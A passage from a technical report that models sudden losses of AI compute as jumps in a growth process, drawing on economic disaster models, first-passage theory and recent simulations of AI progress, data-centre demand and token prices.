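The evidence for the larger losses is indirect. The period contains no sudden fall of 10% or more in the capital stock, so ordinary monthly returns determine α, and the power formula extends the result to disasters larger than any in the sample. Pindyck and Wang argue that investors who understand the risk of a catastrophe will price it even if none occurs. Their argument is reasonable, but the estimate depends on the formula holding far beyond the range of the data.

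Pindyck and Wang check their result against work by Barro and Jin, who fitted the same distribution directly to historical falls in consumption and GDP of at least 10%. Barro and Jin's values of α, 6.27 and 6.86, imply mean losses of about 14% and 13%. Pindyck and Wang call this very close to their own mean loss of 13.7%, which excludes shocks below 10%. However, the 14% and 13% are averages over losses of every size. Excluding losses below 10% raises both to about 22%, so historical disasters were considerably worse than the ones inferred from share prices.

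Neither value of α should be used unchanged in a compute model. With α = 23.17, only about one shock in nine million would destroy at least half of the stock. With α = 6.27, about 2.5% of the shocks that destroy at least a tenth would destroy at least half. In the exponential version of the reference example, 37% of shocks destroy at least half. The capital stock in Pindyck and Wang's model includes buildings, patents and the skills of the whole US workforce, which no single event is likely to halve. AI chips are a much narrower asset, concentrated in far fewer places. Pindyck and Wang's work supports the exponential as a workable form for permanent losses, but gives little guidance on η for compute.

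### Exponential and power-law tails

The log loss could also have a heavier tail than the exponential. In a power-law tail, the probability of exceeding x falls like x raised to a negative power, which is eventually much slower than exp(−ηx). Here, a power-law tail means one in the log loss, not in V, since an exponential log loss already gives a power law in V, of the form v^η.

A log loss that exceeds x with probability (1 + x/1.386)^(−3) has the same mean as the exponential, 0.693. It gives a 30% chance of losing more than half of the stock, compared with 37% under the exponential, and a 5.3% chance of losing more than 90%, compared with 3.6%. A forecaster with a few dozen shocks to study could easily confuse the two distributions. But the chance of losing more than 99% is 1.2%, compared with 0.13% under the exponential.

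Even financial researchers, who have far more data, struggle to tell such tails apart. *On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions* (Heyde and Kou, 2004) explains why this is surprisingly hard with popular statistical methods and why it takes particularly large samples. Kou has warned that even 5,000 observations, about twenty years of daily share prices, may not be enough. If shocks to compute occur once every twenty years, observing 5,000 of them would take 100,000 years. Forecasters therefore have to assume the tail's shape, and those interested in losses above 90% should report results for more than one distribution.

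### Time to reach a threshold

Many AI forecasts estimate when compute will reach some level, such as a hundred times today's. The first time a process reaches a given level is its first-passage time. Jumps complicate the calculation because a process can jump past the level without touching it, by an amount that Kou and Wang (2002) call the overshoot in *First Passage Times of a Jump Diffusion Process*. An exact solution requires the distribution of the overshoot and its relationship to the crossing time, and for most jump distributions nobody knows either.

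Kou's distribution makes the problem solvable because exponential jumps are memoryless. If an upward jump carries the process past the threshold, the overshoot (the part of the jump above the threshold) is exponential with mean 1/η₁, however far below the threshold the jump began. Given that an overshoot occurs, its size is also independent of when it occurs. Kou and Wang use these facts to derive formulas that a computer can evaluate quickly. In one example, the formula took less than two seconds and gave a 25.6% chance of crossing within a year. A simulation with 2,000 time steps took 80 minutes and gave a lower estimate, 25.1%, because it misses crossings when a path passes the threshold and returns between two steps.

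Such results are needed to price options whose payoff depends on the whole path of an asset's price. *Option Pricing Under a Double Exponential Jump Diffusion Model* (Kou and Wang, 2004) applies them to several types, including barrier options, which take effect or end when the price reaches a set level.

A compute model without upward jumps is simpler still. Log compute moves continuously between shocks, and shocks only lower it, so it must pass through every value on the way to a higher level. It therefore reaches that level without overshooting, whatever the distribution of the losses.

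The average crossing time follows from this. Let X(t) be the rise in log compute since the start, and let m be its average rise per year:

m = g + λE(J)

On average, X(t) − mt stays at zero. When m is positive, this remains true if the process stops at the crossing time, τ, so E(X(τ)) = m × E(τ). For a threshold b above the starting level, the absence of an overshoot means that X(τ) is exactly b. Therefore:

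E(τ) = b/m = b/(g + λE(J))

The jump distribution affects the average crossing time only through its mean log size, so a fixed loss and an exponential loss with the same mean log size give the same average.

*The theory of scale functions for spectrally negative Lévy processes* (Kuznetsov, Kyprianou and Rivero, 2011) gives the general theorem. In a Lévy process, changes over separate periods are independent, and changes over periods of equal length have the same distribution. "Spectrally negative" means that the process jumps only downwards, so if it reaches a higher level, it crosses that level continuously. If τ is the time X takes to rise by b, the average of exp(−qτ) is exp(−Φ(q)b) for any positive number q, where Φ is the inverse of the function ψ(θ) = ln E(exp(θX(1))). The slope of ψ at zero is m, so the slope of Φ there is 1/m, which again gives an average crossing time of b/m.

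For a hundredfold rise, b is ln 100 = 4.605. Without shocks, the average time is 4.605/0.916 = 5.0 years. With the shocks of the reference example, m is 0.881 and the average time is 5.2 years. The difference is small because there is a high chance of no delay and a low chance of a long one. Each halving takes about nine months of normal growth to make up, and a 90% loss takes two and a half years.

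The spread of crossing times does depend on the distribution. The same theorem gives their variance:

Var(τ) = b × (σ² + λE(J²))/m³

The standard deviation of the arrival date of a hundredfold rise is 0.37 years without shocks, 0.56 years if every shock destroys half, and 0.69 years with exponential losses. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the average arrival date but disagree about the chance of a long delay.

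If the average rise m is zero or negative, the average crossing time is infinite. At the current growth rate, m would fall to zero if the world's compute halved about 1.3 times a year.

Adding upward jumps to represent breakthroughs brings the overshoot back, but the overshoot can have little effect on the average crossing time. Suppose upward jumps also arrive 0.05 times a year and have an average log size of 0.5, with exponential losses and everything else unchanged. Kou and Wang's formulas then give a 2.6% chance that an upward jump carries the process past the hundredfold level. The average crossing time is 5.09 years, and ignoring the overshoot would change it by about five days.

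Overshoot matters much more when the threshold is a floor, such as the minimum compute needed to keep existing AI services running. A single shock can take compute far below that level. With exponential losses and η = 1.443, a shock that breaks through the floor has a 37% chance of leaving less than half the minimum. Spare capacity makes such a breach less likely but does not reduce its severity.

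## How a sudden loss interacts with exponential growth

### The time cost of a permanent loss

When compute grows exponentially, a loss of a given proportion always costs the same amount of time. Suppose a shock leaves a fraction V of the compute stock, and growth then continues at its old rate, as in Merton's model. Leaving out the small random movements, compute regains its earlier level after a time T that satisfies:

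V × exp(gT) = 1, so T = −ln(V)/g

Since V × exp(gt) equals exp(g(t − T)), the new path is the old path shifted T years later. Every later milestone is therefore delayed by T years, whether it is twice today's compute or a thousand times today's compute.

At 2.5-fold annual growth, a halving delays compute by 0.693/0.916 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. A 10% loss delays it by six weeks. Because the delay depends on the logarithm of V, a 99% loss causes a delay of five years, only twice as long as a 90% loss does. At the reference example's arrival rate, shocks delay compute by an average of two weeks per calendar year.

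Recovery time after a sudden loss depends on how fast the measured quantity grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw compute. A shock that destroyed half of all chips would halve both. At 4.6-fold annual growth, agent capacity would regain its old level in 5.5 months, when raw compute would still be well below its own. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, it would take more than 20 months to recover from a halving.

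### Losing chips while factories keep working

The formula T = −ln(V)/g assumes that a shock reduces future chip deliveries by the same proportion as it reduces installed chips. An attack on data centres would not do that if the chip factories were elsewhere and buyers kept their orders.

Without a shock, the stock grows from K(0) to K(0)exp(gt), so the chips added by time t amount to K(0)(exp(gt) − 1). If a shock at time 0 destroys a share f of the installed chips and the additions continue as planned, compute is:

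K(t) = K(0)(1 − f) + K(0)(exp(gt) − 1) = K(0)(exp(gt) − f)

The missing amount stays at fK(0) while the trend keeps growing, so the shortfall as a share of the trend is f × exp(−gt). If the trend grows 2.5-fold a year, this share shrinks by 60% a year. A 90% loss leaves compute 36% below trend after one year, 14% after two and about 1% after five. This happens even if nobody replaces the lost chips, because planned deliveries are so large that the old stock soon matters little.

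Epoch AI reports that the stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the computing power in use at the end of that year was less than a year old. Epoch AI also found that new flagship Nvidia chips make up most of the existing Nvidia compute within three years.

If production stays intact, compute regains its earlier level after ln(1 + f)/g years, where f is the fraction lost and g is the continuous annual growth rate. A 90% loss takes 8.4 months to make up, compared with two and a half years under Merton's permanent jump. The difference is greatest for a total loss, which takes nine months to make up with production intact but is never recovered in Merton's model.

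Chips also wear out, which makes the shortfall fade faster, because some of the lost chips would have retired anyway. If 30% of chips retire each year, the depreciation rate GATE uses, the shortfall from a 90% loss is 27% after one year and 8% after two.

However, a company that loses its data centres also loses the revenue that would have paid for more chips. Suppose half of all new installations depend on companies' current compute, and the other half follow the old schedule. The shortfall then fades at half the speed, to 57% after one year and 36% after two. If all new installations depend on current compute, the shortfall never fades, and Merton's permanent jump is correct. The lasting damage therefore depends on who pays for the next generation of chips and whether they still can after the shock.

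The risk of a long setback depends heavily on whether losses are permanent. If they are, the reference example gives a 12% chance that compute is below half of trend after five years, ignoring ordinary volatility. If production instead continues on schedule after every shock, the chance is about 0.5%, because only a shock in the last six months or so could still leave compute that far behind.

### Losing production

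A blockade of a chip-producing country has the opposite pattern, with no initial drop but a growing shortfall. One formula covers both cases. Let V be the surviving fraction of installed chips and w the surviving fraction of production, and assume that production then grows at its old rate from the lower level. Compute as a share of trend is:

K(t) / (K(0)exp(gt)) = w + (V − w) × exp(−gt)

The second term fades, so compute settles at the fraction w of its old trend. The long-run delay is −ln(w)/g, whatever happened to the installed chips. The table shows compute as a share of trend for three shocks, assuming no old chips are retired.

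| Years after the shock | Half of chips destroyed | Half of production lost | Half of both lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 92% | 58% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 50.5% | 50% |

Merton's permanent jump is exact only when V equals w, as in the last column. A war that destroyed data centres and chip factories in equal proportion would meet this condition, as would a catastrophe that shrank the whole economy. For an attack on data centres alone, the model is right on the first day and increasingly wrong afterwards. For a lasting blockade or investment crash, it wrongly predicts an immediate drop but gives the right delay in the long run.

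A severe enough loss of production could also reduce total compute, because chips would retire faster than new ones arrived. At a retirement rate of 30% a year, production would have to fall by about three-quarters before the total began to shrink.

How long a production loss lasts depends on what has to be rebuilt. Epoch AI estimates lead times of one to two years for a typical new data centre, about two years for a major upgrade of a chip factory, and four to five years for a new leading-edge factory. These figures are for expansion in normal conditions. Emergency spending could shorten the lead times, and a war could make them much longer.

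Suppose a shock destroys half of chip production and the replacement factories take four and a half years to open. When they open, compute is 49% below trend. If they return production to its old schedule, the shortfall drops to 20% a year later and 8% the year after, but this requires production to double almost at once. If production only continues growing from its lower level, compute stays nine months behind trend permanently.

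### Recovery in models of economic disasters

Economists have had a similar argument about whether disasters do permanent damage. In Barro's model, every disaster is an instant and permanent drop in output.

Gourio (2007), in *Disasters and Recoveries*, objected that output often recovers after a disaster. Standard growth theory predicts this, because people invest and work more after a disaster destroys capital, and output returns quickly towards its old path. Gourio changed the model so that, in the period after a disaster, consumption regains the whole loss with probability π. Otherwise the loss is permanent. For compute, π would be the chance that a shock spares production. With π = 0.5 and a quick recovery, permanent losses in the reference example would occur half as often, and average log growth would be 0.899 a year instead of 0.881.

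A single disaster can also cause both permanent and temporary losses. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2010) splits the logarithm of consumption into a potential level, a "disaster gap" and ordinary noise. A disaster shifts the potential level permanently and opens a gap below it, which then closes by a constant proportion each year. In the paper's example, log consumption falls by about 0.40 in a six-year disaster and later recovers to 0.15 below its starting point. In the paper's data, consumption recovered roughly half of the initial loss after the average disaster.

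The formula with V and w has almost the same structure. If a war destroyed half of the world's AI chips and a fifth of chip production, compute would drop to 50% of trend, rise to 68% after one year and 75% after two, and level off at 80%. The lost production would cause a permanent delay of about three months, and the rest of the gap would close as new chips arrived. A forecaster who treated this war as a halving of compute in Merton's model would get a permanent delay of nine months.

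Some evidence suggests that recovery depends on the type of disaster. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, found that output partially rebounded after civil wars but did not rebound significantly after financial crises. This is consistent with the idea that lost equipment is easier to replace than lost investment, although a country's output depends on far more than its equipment.

### Drops in level, drops in growth and interruptions

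Three kinds of shock are easy to confuse on a chart. A drop in level lowers compute at once but leaves its growth rate unchanged, so on a logarithmic scale the new path runs parallel to the old one. A drop in the growth rate doesn't lower compute immediately, but compute falls further behind its old path for as long as growth stays low. An interruption temporarily takes chips out of use or stops new ones from arriving.

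Economic models can describe a drop in level as a drop in growth. In one of the models in *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (2026), a Poisson number of disasters occurs in each period, and each disaster lowers consumption growth, defined as the change in log consumption over that period. If growth is 5 percentage points lower for one month and then returns to normal, consumption stays about 5% below its old path. Barro and Ursua (2011) do consider lasting changes in growth in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters*, where they combine long-run growth rates that vary over time with changing disaster probabilities to explain why share prices are so volatile.

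#### A growth rate that falls and recovers

A market crash would probably affect the growth of compute, since it would leave the chips intact but reduce orders for new ones. To represent this, let G(t) be the current growth rate of log compute and g its normal value:

d ln K = G dt + σ dW

dG = κ(g − G) dt − D dN

When a shock arrives, dN equals one and the growth rate falls by D. It then returns towards g at a speed set by κ. This is an adaptation for illustration, and the numbers below are assumptions. After a single shock, the growth rate is below normal by D × exp(−κt), and adding up the missing growth gives the shortfall in log compute:

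(D/κ) × (1 − exp(−κt))

Suppose a crash halves the growth rate (D = 0.458) and κ is 0.5, so the growth rate regains half of what it lost in about 17 months.

| Years after the crash | Annual growth rate at that moment | Compute as a share of trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6-fold | 100% |
| 1 | 1.9-fold | 70% |
| 2 | 2.1-fold | 56% |
| 5 | 2.4-fold | 43% |
| Long run | 2.5-fold | 40% |

The growth rate recovers completely, but compute stays below its old trend. The total loss in log compute is D/κ = 0.916, or one year of normal growth, so every later milestone arrives a year late. Compute would need a period of faster-than-normal growth to return to the old trend, which happens automatically when a shock destroys chips but leaves production intact.

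In the long run, this crash has the same effect as a permanent jump that destroys 60% of the compute stock, and it sets compute back by a year. But in the first month, compute still grows by about 4% instead of 8%, and with σ = 0.15 that shortfall is smaller than the typical monthly fluctuation. A forecaster looking for sudden drops in K(t) would therefore not notice the crash.

If the growth rate never recovers, κ is zero and the delay grows without limit. Permanently halving the growth rate adds half a year of delay for every year that passes. After five years, compute is about ten times its starting level, compared with 98 times on the original trend.

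Unless something destroys chips, compute cannot shrink faster than chips are retired. At a retirement rate of 30% a year, the growth rate cannot go below −0.3, so D cannot exceed about 1.2.

#### Interruptions

An electricity shortage, a cyberattack or a government order could switch chips off without damaging them. Raw compute in use would fall suddenly, then rise suddenly when the chips came back. *Rare States and Long-Run Pricing* (2026) contains an economic model of this form, in which consumption moves between a normal state and a disaster state, and recovery is a jump. Kou's independent upward jumps would represent this recovery poorly, because chips can only come back if they first went offline.

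If deliveries continue during the outage, compute returns to its old trend with no lasting delay. An interruption to production does more damage, and its effect depends on how production restarts. Suppose chip production stops for one year. If it resumes at the level it would have reached without the stoppage, compute is 60% below trend at the end of that year, 24% below a year later and 10% below the year after that. If it resumes at the level where it stopped, compute is permanently one year behind its old trend. The outcome would probably fall between the two, since the owners of the idle factories would have gone a year without the revenue or new equipment needed to expand.

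### Why capability seldom falls with compute

A loss of compute is more likely to pause or slow capability growth than to reverse it, because copies of algorithms and trained models usually survive.

People's access to capability could still get worse, because prices would rise with fewer copies of the best models running. Epoch AI considers a milder shortage, caused by growing demand. It expects everyday users to shift to cheaper, smaller models but not necessarily to lose capability, because efficiency is improving fast enough for small models to match today's best ones soon. That reasoning applies to a gradual shortage, but if half of the world's chips disappeared in a week, users would have to make do with existing small models.

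The larger effect is on research. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. With less compute, researchers run fewer or smaller experiments and find improvements more slowly. A company might protect its research by cutting services to customers, but only for as long as it could do without the revenue.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper on international agreements to pause AI development, models compute and capability so that they can move separately. In its scenario, capability rises from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The speed of progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, multiplied by a factor that grows as AI gets better at research. Compute doubles every six months, and the transition takes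 18 months at full speed.

If a leading country stops capability research for 36 months while its compute keeps growing, and then resumes at full speed, it reaches the final level in month 39.6, which is 21.6 months later than without the pause. Compute is 64 times larger when research resumes, which makes research eight times as fast for a given level of capability, so the whole transition takes only 3.6 months. A shock that stopped compute growth as well as research would delay the final level by the full 36 months. The delay therefore depends on whether a pause in AI progress comes from a rule about research or from a shortage of chips.

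According to the same equation, if half of the compute were permanently lost at the start and the rest kept growing at the old rate, the transition would take about 22 months instead of 18. The four-month delay is shorter than the six months compute takes to double because research continues in the meantime at 71% of its normal speed.

### Losses under feedback growth

So far, growth has either kept a constant rate or been disturbed from outside. Some forecasters expect AI progress to speed up by itself once AI does most of the research. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, start from a simple law for this kind of feedback growth:

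dA/dt = cA^(1+ε)

A is the quality of AI software, and c sets the speed of research. If ε is zero, growth is exponential. If ε is positive, the growth rate rises as A improves, and A reaches infinity in finite time. The equation stops being a usable description at this "blow-up".

To find the time to blow-up, consider A^(−ε), which gets smaller as A grows. Differentiating it and substituting the growth law gives:

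d(A^(−ε))/dt = −εA^(−ε−1) × cA^(1+ε) = −εc

So A^(−ε) falls in a straight line and reaches zero after:

T = 1/(εcA^ε)

If a shock reduces A to VA, the remaining time becomes T × V^(−ε).

Li and colleagues use ε = 0.39 and a starting growth rate that would double A every 4.5 months if it stayed constant. The blow-up is then 16.65 months away. Halving A multiplies this by 2^0.39 = 1.31, which gives 21.8 months, so the loss adds about 5.2 months. Under exponential growth at the same starting rate, it would cost 4.5 months. The feedback makes a loss more expensive because the growth rate falls along with A, and the difference is much larger for severe losses:

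| Loss of A | Delay with exponential growth | Delay with feedback growth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 months | 5.2 months |
| 90% | 15 months | 24 months |
| 99% | 30 months | 84 months |

In both columns, the delay is the time needed to regain the old level, after which growth continues exactly as before. For very small ε, the feedback formula gives the same answer as −ln(V)/g.

Unlike in Merton's model, the date of the shock matters in this model, and a shock of a given size delays the blow-up more if it comes earlier. The delay is T × (V^(−ε) − 1), where T is the time remaining before the blow-up. A halving delays it by 5.2 months with 16.65 months to go, 1.9 months with six months to go and nine days with one month to go. Late in the process, A grows so quickly that it makes up the loss almost immediately.

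A loss of A, however large, does not prevent the blow-up as long as some of A survives and c and ε stay the same. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than AI adds research effort, ε is negative, and A grows more slowly than exponentially and does not blow up. The effect of a loss then fades, because a lower A grows proportionally faster and catches up with its old path.

#### A loss of compute changes c

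These results describe a loss of software quality (A), which is an unlikely kind of accident. It could happen if, for example, governments ordered companies to go back to older models and methods. A war that destroyed half the world's chips would leave A unchanged but reduce how much research AI could do.

The law comes from an equation in which progress depends on both existing software and research effort, E:

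dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^a

Here β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and a measures the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, effort is E = kA, where k is the research effort per unit of software quality. Substituting this gives c = k^a and ε = a − β. Li and colleagues use a = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

If effort is proportional to the number of AI systems that the available chips can run, halving compute halves k. This multiplies c by 0.5^1.4 = 0.38 and raises the remaining time from 16.65 months to 44, a delay of 27 months. This delay is more than five times the delay from halving A, because the feedback can repair a drop in A but nothing in the equation restores c.

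A delay of 27 months is a high estimate for this example, for two reasons. First, the exponent of 1.40 is an estimate of returns to research labour, and compute may be a less important input. With Gan's square-root relationship, halving compute would multiply c by 0.71 and delay the blow-up by only 6.9 months. Second, the calculation assumes that compute stays at half its old level until the blow-up. If compute returned to normal after six months, the delay would be 3.7 months even with an exponent of 1.40, because research would lose 62% of its speed for those six months. A complete halt to research would delay the blow-up by the length of the halt.

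Li and colleagues mostly study a random version of this law with upward jumps only, and note that they have not shown that their results hold under negative shocks. The delays calculated here come from the deterministic equation and depend heavily on ε and on the link between compute and research effort, neither of which is known with much confidence. A forecaster who adds shocks to a feedback model should therefore apply them to compute, let compute recover at a realistic speed, and report results for more than one strength of that link.

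## Simulation models of AI that contain jumps or lost compute

Six recent models come close to treating compute as a jump-diffusion with downward jumps. Five include random jumps, but in software quality, productivity, electricity demand, prices or the damage AI causes, not in compute. The sixth removes compute, but on a date the user chooses rather than at random.

### Software improvements that arrive at random

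The feedback law that Li and colleagues start from has a single blow-up date, because growth is smooth. In their random version, software quality A stays constant until an improvement arrives and multiplies it by 1 + H, where H is always positive. Improvements arrive at the rate:

λ(A) = λ₀ × (A/A₀)^ε

A₀ is the starting quality and λ₀ is the starting arrival rate. The arrival rate rises with A because better software does more research, whereas Merton's is constant. The process has no Brownian motion, so all the randomness comes from when improvements arrive and, in some versions, how large they are.

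Suppose every improvement doubles A. With ε = 0.39, each doubling raises the arrival rate by a factor of 2^0.39 = 1.31, which makes the next wait 24% shorter on average. If the first wait averages 4.5 months, the next three average 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. The waits form a geometric series, and their total is finite:

4.5 / (1 − 2^(−0.39)) = 19.0 months

Infinitely many improvements fit into this time, so A passes every finite level. Li and colleagues call the moment when this happens the explosion time. If every improvement has the same size h, and q = (1 + h)^(−ε), the explosion time has:

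mean = 1 / (λ₀(1 − q))

standard deviation / mean = √((1 − q)/(1 + q))

Li and colleagues compare improvements of different sizes at the same initial growth rate of log A. At first, 1% improvements therefore arrive about every two days, and tenfold improvements about every 15 months.

| Size of each improvement | Mean explosion time (months) | 5% to 95% range (months) | Chance of explosion within a year |
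|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | Effectively zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

When improvements are small, the explosion time is close to the smooth equation's 16.65 months, because hundreds of short waits average out. Large, rare improvements make both an early and a very late explosion more likely. With tenfold improvements, the wait for the first one accounts for 83% of the variance in the explosion time. The mean explosion time also rises, because research continues at its initial speed until the first improvement arrives, whereas small improvements would have sped it up sooner.

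Improvements of varying size add uncertainty. In one example, the log of each improvement follows an exponential distribution, like the upward jumps in Kou's model. The explosion time then has a gamma distribution, a standard skewed distribution for waiting times. Although the average log improvement is only 0.43, equivalent to a 53% gain, the 5% to 95% range for the explosion time is about 9 to 33 months, as wide as when every improvement is a doubling.

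As the explosion approaches, the forecast range in this model narrows in months but not as a proportion of the time left. With doublings, the expected time remaining is always 4.2 times the current expected wait, and the 90% range is always 2.1 to 7.1 times that wait.

Large improvements also leave less time to react. Li and colleagues consider an observer who sees every improvement and wants to tell accelerating growth from steady growth with an error rate of 5%. If each improvement is 1%, the observer can decide after 6.6 months on average, with ten months remaining. If each improvement is a doubling, the decision takes 17.3 months on average, with less than two months remaining. Real observers would do worse, because they see model releases and papers instead of a clean list of improvements.

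Uncertainty about ε affects the chance of a very late explosion more than random variation in the waits does. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a range of values for the returns to research effort, which gives a 74% chance that ε is positive and an explosion happens. If it does happen, the median wait in the smooth equation is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7% chance that it exceeds ten.

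None of these results includes a loss. Li and colleagues say that they have not shown that their results are robust to negative shocks, that their model leaves out compute and data, and that the size of an improvement has no direct empirical counterpart. They present their dates as illustrations of the mathematics, not forecasts. A small change in the set-up can remove the explosion. If each improvement takes a fixed time to deploy before it helps with research, A grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite.

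A single loss is easy to add when improvements are doublings. Halving A at the start would stretch the whole distribution by a factor of 1.31, raising the mean from 19.0 to 24.9 months and the 95% point from 31.9 to 41.8. With repeated losses, each loss slows the arrival of improvements while further losses keep arriving at their old rate, so a long run of losses could stop progress for good. The theorem that an explosion is certain whenever ε is positive would then fail, because it depends on every jump being upwards. At the reference example's rate of one halving every twenty years, the chance of progress stopping for good is negligible, since A would have to halve about fifteen times, with no improvements in between, before losses outpaced improvements on average.

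### Rare productivity booms

Economists have also used upward jumps to represent AI progress. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Each year, the AI sector's productivity either stays the same or jumps by a fixed factor.

They infer the factor from the spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Before the boom, these companies had an estimated $620 billion of capital, and their actual and projected investment for 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion. Some of that investment replaces equipment, which depreciates at 25% a year. In the model, the capital that companies want is proportional to productivity, so the rest of the spending shows how large a jump the companies think has occurred. The implied factor is about 2.7, or a log jump of 0.99.

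Wachter and Wachter then allow a 50% chance of another boom in each of 2029 and 2030, which gives a 25% chance of no further boom, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. By 2030, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth, and its share of the economy is between 8% and 39%. After 2030, the chance of a boom is about 4% a year. They derive this figure from share prices, which they take to imply long-run dividend growth of 7% a year. Each boom adds 169% to productivity, and dividing 7% by 169% gives about 4%.

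The 50% is an assumption of maximum uncertainty, and the factor of 2.7 measures what managers believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the investment could be a bubble, in which case companies would lose money, some might go bankrupt, and investment would fall. Their scenarios do not simulate this downward shock to compute growth.

Their model does help explain why the type of shock matters for recovery. In Gourio's disaster model, which they adapt, a shock reduces productivity and capital by the same proportion. The return on new capital does not change, so companies have no extra reason to invest and the loss is permanent, as in Merton's model. A boom raises productivity but leaves capital unchanged, so the return on new capital jumps and investment surges.

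Destroying chips would have a similar effect on investment, because capital would fall but productivity would not. With the model's capital share of one third, losing half of the capital would multiply the return on new capital by 2^(2/3), a 59% increase. In the model's scenarios, companies close a third of the gap between actual and desired capital each year. At that rate, a sector that lost half of its capital would be back to 67% of the desired level after one year and 85% after three, ignoring growth. This calculation adapts the model and assumes that companies can still raise money and buy chips.

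### Compute removed from a forecast

Only one of the six simulations directly removes compute. It starts from Dean's forecast of the world's AI compute and uses Epoch AI's data to divide that compute between the United States and China. A model of software progress from the AI Futures Project then converts each country's compute into effective compute. The simulation removes some of a country's compute, slows software progress accordingly, and measures how much later the country reaches the effective compute needed for a given level of AI, up to superintelligence.

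The user can vary the share of compute lost, whether chip production is lost too, whether the losses continue, and whether the country pools its remaining compute. The main results are:

- A single loss of 50% to 90% of installed compute has little effect on the overall timeline, because new chips soon replace it.
- Losing chip production causes a maximum delay nearly ten times as long, although the delay shrinks if most of the necessary chips are already in place.
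- Continuing losses of both chips and production cause longer delays than a single loss.
- Pooling the surviving compute in one leading project cancels much of the delay.

The simulation suggests a delay of roughly one to five years. If the losses occur in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario. The first two results agree with the replacement formula for chips and production, as expected, since both assume that planned deliveries continue.

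Pooling has such a large effect because a leading company normally controls only part of its country's compute and uses only part of that for research. The simulation assumes that customers would otherwise use 37% of the leading company's compute. After pooling, the leading project receives 90% of the country's surviving and future compute and uses all of it for research. If the company had a quarter of the country's compute before pooling, its research used 0.25 × 0.63, or 16%, of the national total. Pooling would raise this share 5.7-fold to 90%, which is enough to offset the loss of 82% of the country's chips. In some of the simulation's milder cases, the leading project ends up with more research compute than it would have had without the loss.

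Pooling does not restore the world's compute stock, so a jump-diffusion for K(t) would record the full loss even if research at the leading project hardly slowed. Customers and other companies would bear most of that loss. Pooling also works only once, so a government that had already concentrated its compute before the shock would have much less to gain.

The delays depend on two optimistic assumptions about recovery. The first is that governments or investors keep paying for the original build-out, although a war or the threat of further losses would probably scare investors away. The second is that software keeps improving quickly with less compute, but how much research depends on compute is uncertain.

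The simulation also does not estimate how likely a loss is. The user chooses its date and size, and the model has no arrival rate or distribution of losses. It is therefore a stress test that estimates the damage if a shock happens. A jump-diffusion model would also need to include the probability of a shock.

### New data centres as jumps

Compute arrives in lumps too, because a data centre adds a large amount of capacity when it opens. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, model this for the Texas electricity grid. Their data-centre demand is a compound Poisson process:

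D(t) = D(0) + Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

D is demand in gigawatts (GW) at a fixed reference price, and each Y is the demand from one new data centre. Demand starts at 8 GW, and about 26 data centres arrive a year. Their sizes follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 0.225 GW and a standard deviation of 1.54 GW, fitted to operating and planned sites in Texas. Demand therefore grows by an average of 6 GW a year.

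The distribution of sizes is extremely lopsided, with a median of only about 0.03 GW, but roughly one new data centre a year exceeds 1 GW. Over six years, the process adds 36 GW on average, with a standard deviation of nearly 20 GW. If every data centre had the average size, the standard deviation would be less than 3 GW. For Texas data centres, uncertainty about size therefore matters much more than uncertainty about how many arrive, because many arrive every year but a few very large ones dominate the total. The opposite is true in the reference example for compute shocks, where uncertainty about whether a shock happens matters much more than uncertainty about its size.

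Power plants also arrive at random. Each technology has its own arrival rate and a fixed plant size. For example, gas plants of 250 megawatts arrive at a rate of ten a year, and solar farms of 50 megawatts at forty a year. All technologies together add about 5.8 gigawatts a year. The price adjusts until demand equals supply, and data centres are less sensitive to price than other customers. In 1,000 simulations of 2025 to 2031, the average wholesale price rises from $30 to $33.43 per megawatt-hour, with a standard deviation of $5.87. Data centres end up with 27.6% of demand on average.

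Three features make the process unsuitable as a model of compute shocks. Every jump is upwards because Crosier and colleagues, who are studying long-term growth, leave out plant retirements and outages. The jumps also add a number of gigawatts instead of multiplying the existing total. Adding 6 GW a year gives 75% growth in the first year but only about 16% in the sixth, so a version for compute would need jumps that become larger or more frequent as the total grows. Finally, electricity is an imperfect measure of compute, since newer chips perform more operations with the same power.

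A second version of the model replaces the fixed arrival rate of power plants with one that an investor chooses. Building more plants costs money and lowers the price of electricity from plants the investor already owns, so the investor eventually stops building even though demand is still growing. The same incentive could slow recovery from a loss of compute. If one company owned most of the surviving chips, it would profit from the shortage and have less reason to end it. Competition would weaken this effect, but a recovery model that assumes fixed deliveries omits it.

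### Jumps in the price of AI

AI companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, proposes futures contracts that would let companies fix the price of tokens in advance, and tests the idea with a jump-diffusion. If X is the logarithm of the token price, it follows:

dX = κ(θ(t) − X) dt + σ dW + J dN

The first term pulls the price back towards a long-term level, θ(t), which falls by about 30% a year as technology improves and varies slightly with the season. Ordinary volatility is 0.40. Jumps arrive three times a year. Log jumps have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so about two-thirds of jumps raise the price and one-third lower it.

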